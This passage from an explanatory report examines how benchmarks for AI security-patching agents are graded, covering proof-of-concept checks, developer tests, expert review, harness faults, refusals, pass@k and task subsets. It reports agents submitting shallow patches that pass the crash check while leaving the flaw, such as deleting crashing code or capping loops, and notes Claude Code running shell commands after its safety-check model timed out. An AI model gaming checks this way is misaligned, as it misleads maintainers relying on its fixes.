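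| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, grading by the PoC alone gives a score 1.83 times as high as the full rule does. It also changes the ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth by share of original PoCs stopped but eighth by tasks solved. It solves slightly fewer tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stops far fewer PoCs.

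Codex's percentages correspond to stopping the original PoC in 207 of the 213 tasks and solving 126. The other 81 patches that stopped the original PoC failed the full rule. Of these, 33 still crashed on a related PoC. The remaining 48 stopped every PoC but failed a check of normal behaviour, so a rule that checked only the original and related PoCs would have accepted them.

The factor of 1.83 does not apply to other benchmarks, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose fixes lie outside the crash stack. A shallow patch at the crash site is especially likely to be wrong for such flaws.

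### How the bad patches on PatchBench go wrong

Shen and colleagues read patches that stopped the original PoC but failed the full rule, and found four recurring patterns:

- The agent adds a check close to the crash, which blocks only one route to the flaw. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays.
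- The agent changes the wrong part of the program and alters its results. In Assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop skipped some faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but also changed the number of faces in the result.
- The agent deletes the code that crashes. Buttercup prevented an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by removing the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.
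- The agent adds a check that is too broad, so the program also rejects valid inputs.

The first pattern was the most common. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 patches, and for 47 of 87 from Claude Code.

The researchers also tested the effect of comparing outputs by removing that check and keeping all the others. The share of tasks solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. They then read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and concluded that every one was a genuine failure.

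Comparisons don't always give such clear results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses PatchDiff, an earlier study of 877 ordinary bug patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. Running all the available developer tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Comparing behaviour with the reference fix flagged 260, including 215 that those tests missed. But when reviewers read 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about 51. Sometimes nobody has specified what the program should do with an unusual input, or the reference fix has changed some behaviour by accident. PatchBench's hand-checked reference fixes may have reduced this problem.

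Even PatchBench's full rule accepts some bad patches. The researchers found by manual review that 7.1% of accepted patches from Codex and 6.8% from Atlantis left part of the cause unfixed. These patches fail in situations that none of the fuzzed inputs produced. Counting them as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

### Developer's tests and three generations of Claude

Developers' tests are a simpler way to check intended behaviour, because the maintainers have already written them. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They included a bug only if the maintainers added or substantially changed a test when fixing it. A patch must build, stop the PoC, pass the regression tests and then pass the developers' test.

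In October 2026, they reported results for three Claude models in the same harness:

| Model | Stops PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 passes the PoC check on nearly every task in the benchmark. But of the 101 patches that pass this check, 33 fail the developer's test. The regression tests hardly distinguish the models, since nearly all patches pass them.

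Le and colleagues conclude that models improved much faster at suppressing symptoms than at satisfying developer's tests. Whether their figures support this depends on the measure. The developer's-test pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points, more than the PoC rate's 12.5. But PoC failures fell proportionally more, from 25 tasks to 11, while developer's-test failures fell from 63 to 44. The gap between the two pass rates was large in all three generations.

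One objection to developers' tests is that they measure agreement with the maintainers' design as well as security. The defensive PHP patch, for example, fails the developer's test although it prevents the memory error. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be incomplete or too narrow. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch is closer to what the maintainers intended, not as proof that it is correct. They also expect their selection to favour well-maintained projects, and say their percentages should not be applied to bugs in general.

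The objection is weaker when the test covers behaviour users are entitled to expect. PHP is meant to accept mixed calls to `range()`, so a patch that rejects them has broken the function, whatever one thinks of the design. The objection is stronger when several designs would be reasonable and the test accepts only one. Le and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 failures were insecure patches, broken functions or acceptable alternatives, so the share of flaws that Opus 4.7 made secure could be considerably higher than its 60.7% pass rate.

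They also describe the pass rate on the developer's tests as a lower bound on the real quality of patches. That would be true only if no bad patch ever passed those tests, which is doubtful because some bad patches passed even PatchBench's broader checks.

### What human reviewers found in AIxCC

A human reviewer can judge a patch without relying on a fixed set of inputs. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), the reviewer works out the cause from the crash report and the PoC's behaviour, then decides whether the patch removes that cause or only guards the crash site. The paper says these judgements are usually reliable but too laborious for today's backlogs.

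Zhang and colleagues used human review to count the bad patches that pass automatic checks on the 63 flaws from the AIxCC final. They tested an August 2025 version of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Atlantis, the winning system. Both received working PoCs and crash reports. Two experts then examined the patches that built, stopped the PoC and passed functional tests.

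| Agent | Passed all automatic checks | Rejected by the experts | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval was slightly ahead before the review and slightly behind after it. The language models cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. Each set of patches took a person-week to review, which is why few benchmarks make human review part of the standard rule.

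Many of the rejected patches had faults that a crash test cannot detect. When a program ran for too long, agents often capped the number of iterations instead of correcting the infinite loop. One patch for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for the archive library Commons Compress, replaced relative links with absolute ones, when it should only have checked that the links were safe. A patch for systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a memory leak by removing a call that frees memory.

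Shen and colleagues cite this study as showing that 16% to 38% of patches from Atlantis and Claude Code were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. The 16% comes from the competition, where 6 of the 37 counted patches from Atlantis were wrong, and the 38% comes from the later experiment, where 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches were rejected. Atlantis had to find the flaws first and filtered its own patches before submitting them, so the two percentages don't measure reliability on the same work.

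Error rates in the competition varied widely. Buttercup got 5 of its 24 patches wrong. Two other teams had error rates of 68% and 77%, mostly because they submitted many invalid patches for one or two challenges. The team Shellphish had no errors in 11 patches. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the perfect record was due to strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched.

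Experts also make mistakes when they write the fixes themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files. Its maintainers' fix for CVE-2020-1747 was incomplete and still let attackers run their own code, which led to a second entry, CVE-2020-14343.

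## When are good patches failed, and what else in the scoring moves the result?

A false fail is a sound patch that the grading rule rejects. False fails lower the pass rate, while weak checks raise it by allowing false passes. Some false fails occur because the tests accept only one way of fixing the flaw. Others occur because the agent's edits conflict with the maintainers' tests, or because the software that runs the tests has faults. The score also depends on how the benchmark counts partial repairs, refusals and repeated attempts.

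### Tests that accept only one fix

Suppose the maintainers fix a flaw by putting a permission check in a new helper function, and add a test that calls this function by name. A patch that makes the same check without a helper function may be just as secure, but it fails the test because the function doesn't exist.

Such a test fails before the official fix and passes after it, as benchmarks require, but it may fail on the vulnerable version only because it doesn't compile there. *ExploreRepair* leaves out seven PatchEval tasks whose tests don't compile against the vulnerable code. Its best system repaired 71.6% of the remaining 169 tasks, but the figure would be 68.8% if the seven were counted as failures.

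In Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark of 20 CVEs, five tests rejected sound patches, possibly because Claude Sonnet had seen the official fix and tested for its details. According to a revision note of May 28, 2026, in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, correcting these tests raised each model's pass rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four more passes in 60 runs. The ranking did not change, but Gatti Pinheiro now reported as statistically significant several gaps between OpenAI's models and Poolside's Laguna models that had not been significant before the correction.

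### PatchEval before and after its revision

The maintainers of PatchEval found that some of its PoC tests, which they had adapted from the projects' regression tests, were too closely tied to particular patches. In July 2026 they released *PatchEval-Verified* (2026), with updated test environments for all 230 runnable CVEs. The best result it reports is 193 of 230 (83.9%), from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The best result Wei and colleagues reported in 2025, under the same basic rule of one patch and no feedback, was 53 of 230 (23.0%).

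These figures do not show how much the revised tests raised scores, because the two tables have no model in common. The agent that scored 23.0% also had an easier task, since it received the vulnerable functions, while agents in PatchEval-Verified get only the description and the repository. The original result closest to that setup is 43 of 230 (18.7%), from Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands.

High scores were possible with the original tests. In May, before the revision, *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that its system had repaired 73.8% of 225 usable PatchEval tasks with the small model GPT-5 mini. But the system reran the benchmark's tests after each failed patch and used the error messages to write the next one. An agent with that feedback can adapt its patch to a narrow test, so the result does not show that the original tests were fair to other designs.

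| System | Tests | Help beyond the description and repository | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | None | 43 of 230 (18.7%) |
| SWE-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | Vulnerable functions | 53 of 230 (23.0%) |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | Vulnerable functions and test feedback | 129 of 230 (56.1%) |
| ContraFix, GPT-5 mini | Original | Failing test and test feedback | 166 of 225 (73.8%) |
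| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | None | 193 of 230 (83.9%) |

One later result is closer to a like-for-like comparison. In *EviRepair*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.2 in the OpenCode harness and reported 60.9% on PatchEval's 230 tasks. The PatchEval-Verified table lists 67.0% for the same model and harness, or 14 more tasks. But Shi and colleagues do not state which version of the tests they used, and their time limit and network rules may also have differed. When they moved GLM-5.2 from OpenCode to Codex, its score rose to 67.4%, so changing the harness alone can produce a difference of this size.

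Measuring the effect of the revision would require grading the same patches with both sets of tests, as Gatti Pinheiro did for the 20 CVEs. The revision won't necessarily raise pass rates, because the maintainers also made some tests stricter. They warn that the official fix may now fail on some tasks. A model that reproduced the official fix exactly would also fail those tasks, which would be the correct result if the fix was incomplete.

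### Fiber: a correct fix that failed

A sound patch can also fail because the harness cannot run the test. Le and colleagues describe such a case in Fiber, a web framework written in Go. The flaw was in a function that checks whether a request comes from the local machine. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed the cause the same way the maintainers did. It then expanded the function's existing test to cover the new behaviour and imported Go's `net` package in the test file.

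The maintainers had changed the same test file, renaming the test, rewriting its contents and adding the same import. The benchmark stored these changes as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with the lines around them. To apply a diff, `git apply` has to find the original lines. The agent had already replaced them, so `git apply` rejected the whole diff. The maintainers' test never ran, and the harness recorded a failure.

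Le and colleagues now restore every file that the maintainers' test diff changes before they apply the diff. This removes the agent's edits to those test files but keeps its fix. They also recommend that reports distinguish between tests that could not be applied and tests that ran and failed.

Collisions like this affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run on their 112 bugs. Some of those patches would have failed the test anyway, so the share of false fails was lower. The error mainly penalises agents that follow good practice by writing tests for their own fixes, so it can distort comparisons between agents. According to Le and colleagues, SWE-bench applies its tests in the same way and does not handle these collisions.

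### Other errors in the pipeline

Claude Code also caused delays that did not appear in the agent's transcript. It sent each shell command to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for a safety check before running it. Le and colleagues had not set up access to that model, so each request hung for about 120 seconds before Claude Code went ahead anyway, and 30 commands would add an hour. Large projects lost the most time because they needed more commands. The researchers found the cause only by comparing running times with the log of model requests, and they fixed it with a single setting.

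Final scores don't distinguish timeouts from failed repairs. In the original PatchEval study, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 45 of the 230 vulnerabilities when run in SWE-Agent but only 6 when run in Claude Code, where 218 of its 224 failures were runs that exceeded the 30-minute limit. Wei and colleagues suspected that Claude Code worked poorly with other companies' models, but they could not inspect the program to check. The score of 6 is therefore weak evidence of how well DeepSeek-R1 repairs code.

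A test can run properly and still produce the wrong result if the harness misreads its output. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* discusses UTBoost, an audit of SWE-bench that corrected the scripts for reading test logs. These corrections alone changed the outcomes of 64 patches in one subset of the benchmark and 79 in another, overlapping subset.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score a run that produces no patch. PatchEval-Verified records an empty patch and counts it as a failed repair. This keeps the denominator at 230, but a harness crash lowers the pass rate as much as an insecure patch. The benchmark's evaluator sorts failures into errors in applying the patch, compiling, validating and running, so readers can look for crashes if researchers publish the breakdown.

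### Partial credit

Most repair benchmarks count a patch as either a pass or a fail. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) also report a partial score in *SecProbe*. They used AI agents to build 353 programs, each with several planted flaws, and tested nine models in two harnesses. The models had to find and repair the flaws. A hidden grader gave each result up to 100 points for working functions and blocked attacks. The pass rate is the share of runs that scored 100, and the mean score is the average over all runs.

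Which model leads depends on the measure. Among combinations of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Terminus-2 had the highest pass rate, at 28.3%, but Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent had the highest mean score, at 76.4.

The mean score looks high partly because the unrepaired programs already averaged 44.5, mostly for functions that still worked. A model that changed nothing would get that score. Kimi K3 gained 31.9 of the 55.5 points available above that baseline, or 58%. The weakest combination averaged 50.9, 6.4 points above the unrepaired code.

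The strict pass rate is low partly because each program has several flaws, 3.6 on average. An agent with a 70% chance of repairing each flaw, independently of the others, would fully repair a program with four flaws only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A pass rate of 28% on such programs is therefore not directly comparable with 28% on a benchmark with one flaw per task.

Partial credit makes sense when each point represents a separate vulnerability, because repairing three of four leaves an attacker fewer ways in. It is less useful for a single flaw, since a patch that blocks most attacks can still leave the program open to the rest.

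### Refusals

Some models refuse cybersecurity tasks, or their providers block the requests. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) counts refusals as failures. The benchmark has 60 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw and produce a PoC, and 56 in which it must patch one. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a combined score of 55.4%. A separate entry for the same model with verified access for cybersecurity work, labelled "CVP", scored 74.6%.

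Refusals would explain the whole gap if the public version refused about 26% of the tasks, assuming that those tasks were of average difficulty and that it did as well as the verified version on the rest. The two scores alone do not show whether it refused that many. The public version used fewer tokens per task (4.8 million compared with 6.8 million), which is consistent with refusals cutting some runs short, but it could also have given up early for other reasons.

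A similar pair of entries shows that other factors can affect the score. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as a way for defenders to use general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adapted to their work. Daybreak Blue scored 73.0% on CyberBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access scored 76.3%. If both entries used the same model, looser safeguards did not raise the score, and the 3.3-point difference had some other cause, possibly chance. Such causes could also explain part of the much larger gap for Opus 5.5.

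Refusals may also have affected the PoC tasks far more than the patching tasks. SecurityWeek reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, which are closer to producing a PoC than to writing a patch. The combined percentages appear to be plain averages of the PoC and patching pass rates. If so, the public version of Opus 5.5 could have produced 15 PoCs and 48 correct patches, and the verified version 37 PoCs and 49 correct patches. Nearly the whole gap would then come from PoCs. But other combinations give the same percentages, so the gap is not evidence that the public version is worse at repair.

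Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the score. A company choosing a model for its security team gets no patch when the model refuses, so counting refusals as failures is reasonable. For a researcher estimating what the model could do, a refused task is missing data, though leaving out refused tasks can introduce a different bias if models refuse harder tasks more often. Providers sometimes pass a blocked request to another model. Vals AI marks such results and offers an alternative score that counts them as failures.

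### Repeated attempts

A model may repair a vulnerability on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate with one attempt per task. To estimate pass@k for a task, researchers run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no pass. If 5 of 10 attempts pass, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 10 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or 91.7%. The benchmark's overall figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

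If a model is known to have a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, it fails three times in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so its pass@3 is 87.5%. Its chance of passing all three attempts is also 12.5%. The same model could therefore score 12.5%, 50% or 87.5%, depending on the scoring convention.

An overall pass rate of 50% does not always produce these figures. If a model always repairs half of the tasks and never repairs the other half, it scores 50% under all three conventions. Researchers therefore cannot calculate pass@3 from the overall pass rate alone and have to run several attempts on each task.

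Giving a weak model many attempts can make it look capable. In the 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, only 5% of attempts passed, but 8 of the 12 real flaws counted as repaired. Combining the results of different systems has a similar effect. In the original PatchEval study, the best of 13 systems repaired 53 vulnerabilities, but 98 were repaired by at least one system and only 5 by all 13.

Pass@k is useful if someone can reliably pick the good patch. In a benchmark, the hidden tests do this. Maintainers with a new vulnerability usually have no such tests, so they would have to review all k patches. The share of tasks repaired on every attempt is more relevant for a tool that applies patches without review.

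### How false passes and false fails combine

Let the true rate be the share of tasks for which the model's patch is sound. The false-fail rate is the share of sound patches that the grading rule rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad patches that it accepts. Then:

```
observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate)
              + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate
```

Suppose a model produces sound patches for 60 of 100 tasks, and the grading rule has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 30%.

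| | Patches | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Bad | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 34 |

The observed rate is 66%, only six points too high, but the rule graded 18 patches wrongly. If the false-fail rate were 20%, the rule would accept 48 sound patches and 12 bad ones. The observed rate would then be correct at 60%, even though the rule had graded 24 patches wrongly. A plausible overall score therefore doesn't show that the grading is accurate.

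Grading errors also shrink the observed differences between models. With the original error rates, a second model with a true rate of 70% would have an observed rate of 72%, so the real gap of 10 points would appear as 6.

If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

```
true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate)
          / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)
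```

Researchers seldom know both rates. When they review patches by hand, they often look only at those that passed. In SecProbe, for example, an expert judged 8 of 100 passing patches incomplete. This is the share of accepted patches that are bad, not the share of bad patches that the rule accepts. In the invented example, the first share is 12 of 66 (18%) and the second is 12 of 40 (30%). To estimate both error rates, reviewers also have to examine rejected patches. They have to do this separately for each model because error rates can differ between models. For instance, an agent that edits test files is more likely to get false fails like the one in Fiber.

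## How much does the pass rate depend on which tasks are chosen?

Even with perfect grading, the same agent can pass 49% of the tasks in one part of a benchmark and 88% in another. Researchers often run only a subset of a benchmark because every task takes time, storage and money. The conclusions a reader can draw from the result depend on how the researchers picked the subset.

### Four kinds of subset

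| Kind | Selection rule | What the pass rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Every task has the same chance of selection | An estimate of the full pass rate, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tasks |
| Convenience subset | Whatever runs reliably or cheaply | A statement about those tasks, and about the rest only if they are similar |
| Difficulty-filtered subset | Tasks that are easier or harder by a stated rule | A statement about easy or hard tasks, with the full pass rate probably lower or higher |
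| Predictive subset | A few tasks whose results tracked the full score for earlier models | A calculated estimate of the full score, if the new model resembles the earlier ones |

Even a random draw represents only the benchmark it comes from, which has already lost many kinds of vulnerability during construction.

The result on a subset also puts firm limits on the full score, no matter how the subset was chosen. Suppose a tool passes 68 of the 113 tasks in AutoPatchBench-Lite (60%). The full benchmark has 23 more tasks, so the tool would score between 68 of 136 (50%) if it failed them all and 91 of 136 (67%) if it passed them all. For a small subset, the limits are too wide to be useful. A tool that passed 12 of 20 tasks, also 60%, could score anywhere from 9% to 94% on all 136. Any narrower conclusion depends on how the 20 tasks were selected.

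### Different parts of the same benchmark

Shi and colleagues ran three systems, each with the same three models, on PatchEval and both parts of SEC-bench (200 CVE tasks and 100 tasks from OSS-Fuzz). The systems were Codex, OpenCode, and their own EviRepair, which uses separate agents to diagnose the flaw, review the evidence and write the patch.

| System and model | SEC-bench, CVE | SEC-bench, OSS-Fuzz | PatchEval, Go | PatchEval, Python | PatchEval, JavaScript |
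|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64.5% | 90.0% | 74.7% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Codex, GLM-5.2 | 49.0% | 88.0% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Codex, Qwen3.8-27B | 41.5% | 75.0% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.0% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 71.0% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 93.0% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
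| EviRepair, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.5% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 81.8% |
| EviRepair, GLM-5.2 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| EviRepair, Qwen3.8-27B | 90.0% | 87.0% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

On the CVE part of SEC-bench, EviRepair averages 92.8% over the three models, OpenCode 14 points less and Codex 41 points less. On the OSS-Fuzz part, EviRepair averages 93.7%, OpenCode 1.4 points less and Codex 9.4 points less, so a researcher who ran only those tasks would find little difference between EviRepair and OpenCode. Adding the 100 OSS-Fuzz tasks to the 200 CVE tasks also raises the overall pass rate of Codex with GLM-5.2 from 49.0% to 62.0%.

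Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the sanitizer reports that come with OSS-Fuzz tasks, which show where the program crashed. But SEC-bench supplies such reports for its CVE tasks too. A more likely explanation is that the crash is closer to the flaw in the OSS-Fuzz tasks. The results by type of flaw are consistent with this. All three systems did well on heap buffer overflows, where the program usually crashes at the place that needs fixing. EviRepair's lead was largest on errors such as using memory after its release, where the mistake often happened much earlier than the crash.

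The low Codex scores come from running Codex with other companies' models. Codex passed 97.3% of the same benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the study by Shen and colleagues. The two studies had different time and cost limits, but Codex's score on SEC-bench also varied by model within Shi and colleagues' study, from 73.0% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 52.7% with Qwen3.8-27B. A Codex score is therefore uninformative without the model's name.

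On PatchEval, no language is easiest for every combination of system and model. The average pass rates across all nine combinations are close, at 70% for Go, 77% for Python and 75% for JavaScript. Individual combinations vary much more. OpenCode with GLM-5.2 scores 21 points higher on JavaScript than on Go, while EviRepair with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 10 points lower. The choice of language can also reverse a ranking. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, EviRepair leads OpenCode on all 230 tasks (89.1% to 87.8%), but OpenCode leads on the 77 JavaScript tasks by four tasks, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

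The type of weakness matters as well. The three systems performed similarly on SQL injection and code injection, which have well-known fixes. EviRepair's advantage was largest on authorization flaws, where the patch has to distinguish the requests a program should allow from those it should refuse. A subset of mostly injection flaws would hide that advantage.

### Flaws whose fix is far from the crash

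When Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, since the maintainers' fix was there in about two-thirds of the tasks. In the other 92 tasks, where the maintainers fixed the flaw elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still edited a function on the crash stack and passed the PoC check. Some of these patches may be sound, because a flaw can have more than one good fix. But a check added at the crash site may stop only the reported input, as in the mruby example.

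Shen and colleagues therefore built PatchBench only from flaws that the maintainers had fixed off the crash stack. They selected them from ARVO as follows:

1. List the functions that the maintainers' fix changed. If the fix changed a shared definition, list the functions that use it when the PoC runs.
2. Run the PoC and record the chain of function calls when the program first reaches one of these functions. Record the chain again at the crash.
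3. Discard the task if the fix is in a function on the crash stack.
4. Compare the two chains, and discard the task if they overlap too much.

The overlap score is the number of functions that appear in both chains, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

```
overlap = functions in both chains / functions in either chain
```

The score is 0 if the chains share no functions and 1 if they contain the same functions. PatchBench accepts tasks with a score of at most 1/2.

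Suppose a program crashes in the call chain `main`, `parse`, `read_header`, `copy_name`, and the fix belongs in `check_length`, which `read_header` also calls. The chain to the fix is `main`, `parse`, `read_header`, `check_length`. Although the fix is off the crash stack, the two chains share three of their five distinct functions, a score of 0.6, so the task is excluded because the fix is too easy to locate. Now suppose the chain to the fix is `main`, `compile`, `build_table`, and the program later crashes in `main`, `run`, `lookup`. These chains share one of their five distinct functions, a score of 0.2, so the task qualifies.

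This selection did not make the PoC check harder to pass. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC about as often on PatchBench as on SEC-bench, and its score fell only under PatchBench's full grading rule. Measuring how much the choice of flaws contributed to that fall would require also applying the full rule to flaws whose fixes are in code on the crash stack.

PatchBench also contains only one type of flaw, which makes up 31% of SEC-bench. Its pass rates are good evidence of how agents handle crashes that occur far from their cause, but they probably understate how often the same agents would repair C and C++ flaws in general.

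### Simple fixes and reliable grading

AutoPatchBench-Lite does the opposite of PatchBench and keeps the simpler fixes. Its size and definition depend on the version. Meta's 2025 announcement described 113 of 136 tasks in which the cause lies within a single function. The documentation, Meta's *AutoPatch*, lists 120 of 142 tasks that one "hunk" (a continuous block of changed lines) can fix. The definitions differ because a fix within one function may change two separate blocks. Reports of a Lite score should therefore give the version and the number of tasks.

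The documentation also offers a sample of 20 tasks and recommends it to users who are unsure where to begin. The sample needs about 500 gigabytes of storage, compared with 3 terabytes for the full set, and is useful for checking that the software works. But the documentation doesn't include how the 20 tasks were chosen, so a pass rate on them is weak evidence about the other 122.

CyberBench 1.1 uses a convenience subset of patching tasks. Vals AI reran the benchmark without internet access and with a stricter grader, and kept the 56 patching tasks that it could grade reliably in this setup. Removing unreliable tasks reduces false passes and false fails, but it can also change the mix of flaws. For example, a program whose output varies from run to run is hard to compare with a reference version, so flaws in such programs are more likely to be dropped. Vals AI warns that scores from versions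 1 and 1.1 are not directly comparable. A change in a model's score between them could come from the tasks, the grader or the loss of internet access.

The 56 tasks also come from OSS-Fuzz, and the agent receives both the PoC and the crash report. In this respect, they resemble the part of SEC-bench on which all three of Shi and colleagues' systems did well. A high CyberBench patching score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would repair flaws described only in words.

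### Dropping the tasks that no model solved

In Gatti Pinheiro's study of 20 CVEs, four were not repaired by any model under any of the three descriptions. Each model made 12 attempts in total on these four CVEs, so leaving them out would reduce its runs from 60 to 48 without removing any passes.

| Model | Passes | Pass rate on all 60 runs | Pass rate on the remaining 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
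| GPT-5.4 nano | 29 | 48.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 43.3% | 54.2% |
| Laguna XS.2 | 20 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Laguna M.1 | 19 | 31.7% | 39.6% |

The leader's pass rate rises from 50% to 62.5%, although the models and their ranking are unchanged. Every pass rate is multiplied by 60/48, or 1.25, so the gap between first and last place grows by the same factor, from 18.3 to 22.9 percentage points.

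Removing the easiest tasks as well exaggerates the gaps between models further. When the models received the full advisory, GPT-5.5 repaired 12 of the 20 CVEs (60%) and Laguna XS.2 repaired 8 (40%). Without the three CVEs that all five models repaired and the four that none did, the two models would score 9 of 13 (69%) and 5 of 13 (38%). The difference is still four CVEs, but the gap grows from 20 to 31 percentage points.

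PatchBench has an even larger group of unsolved tasks. All 11 agents it tested failed the same 67 of its 213 tasks. Without those tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol would score 126 of 146, or 86.3%, instead of 59.2%.

An unsolved task may be worth removing, since a faulty test can reject every sound patch. Gatti Pinheiro had already found five tests that rejected some sound patches, but concluded that the four unsolved CVEs were not defective. In most cases the models had edited the code, but never well enough to remove the flaw. Removing these tasks would discard evidence of what the models cannot do. A fair rule is to remove a task only if someone can show that it is defective without referring to the models' scores.

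### Predicting a full score from a few tasks

If many earlier models have run a full benchmark, their results show which tasks are easy, which are hard and which the same models tend to pass or fail. Researchers can use this to estimate a new model's full score from its results on a few tasks.

One method is item response theory, which comes from the design of examinations. It places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In its simplest form:

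```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))
```

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. Researchers estimate task difficulties from earlier results, run the new model on a few tasks, and find the ability that best fits its passes and failures. They can then calculate its expected score on the tasks it didn't attempt.

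A task is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. If p is the chance of success, the information from one task is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 at a 50% chance but only about 0.05 at 95%, because a pass is almost certain. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used item response theory to choose 100 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, less than 1% of the total, and estimated the full score with an average error of under 2 percentage points.

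Another method uses anchor points, which are items chosen to represent larger groups. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) grouped questions together if earlier models that were confident or unsure about one tended to be so about the others, then took the most central question from each group. In its tests on language classification, 1 to 30 anchor points ranked models more accurately than the same number of random questions.

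One way to estimate a full score is to weight each anchor by the size of its group. Suppose 100 repair tasks fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20. If a model passes the anchors for the first and third groups but fails the one for the second, its estimated score is 70%. The raw pass rate on the three anchors is 67%, but the two figures could differ much more with other group sizes.

These methods can rank models well overall and still fail to separate similar ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) counted a comparison as reliable if the small subset put two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU-Pro questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart. On most of the tests studied, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods once the subset had about 250 questions.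 PatchEval, PatchBench and AutoPatchBench each have fewer than 250 runnable tasks, so it may be hard to choose a subset that is both small and precise.

### When a new model differs from the earlier ones

The relationships between tasks may not hold for a much stronger model. If every earlier model failed the same 30 tasks, their results don't show which of the 30 a better model would solve first.

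*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 items for each new model. One experiment drew the earlier and new models at random from the same pool. The other used the lowest-scoring half as the earlier models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

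| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate on a random draw | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random draw with a formula fitted to earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with a fitted formula | 3.6 | 13.4 |
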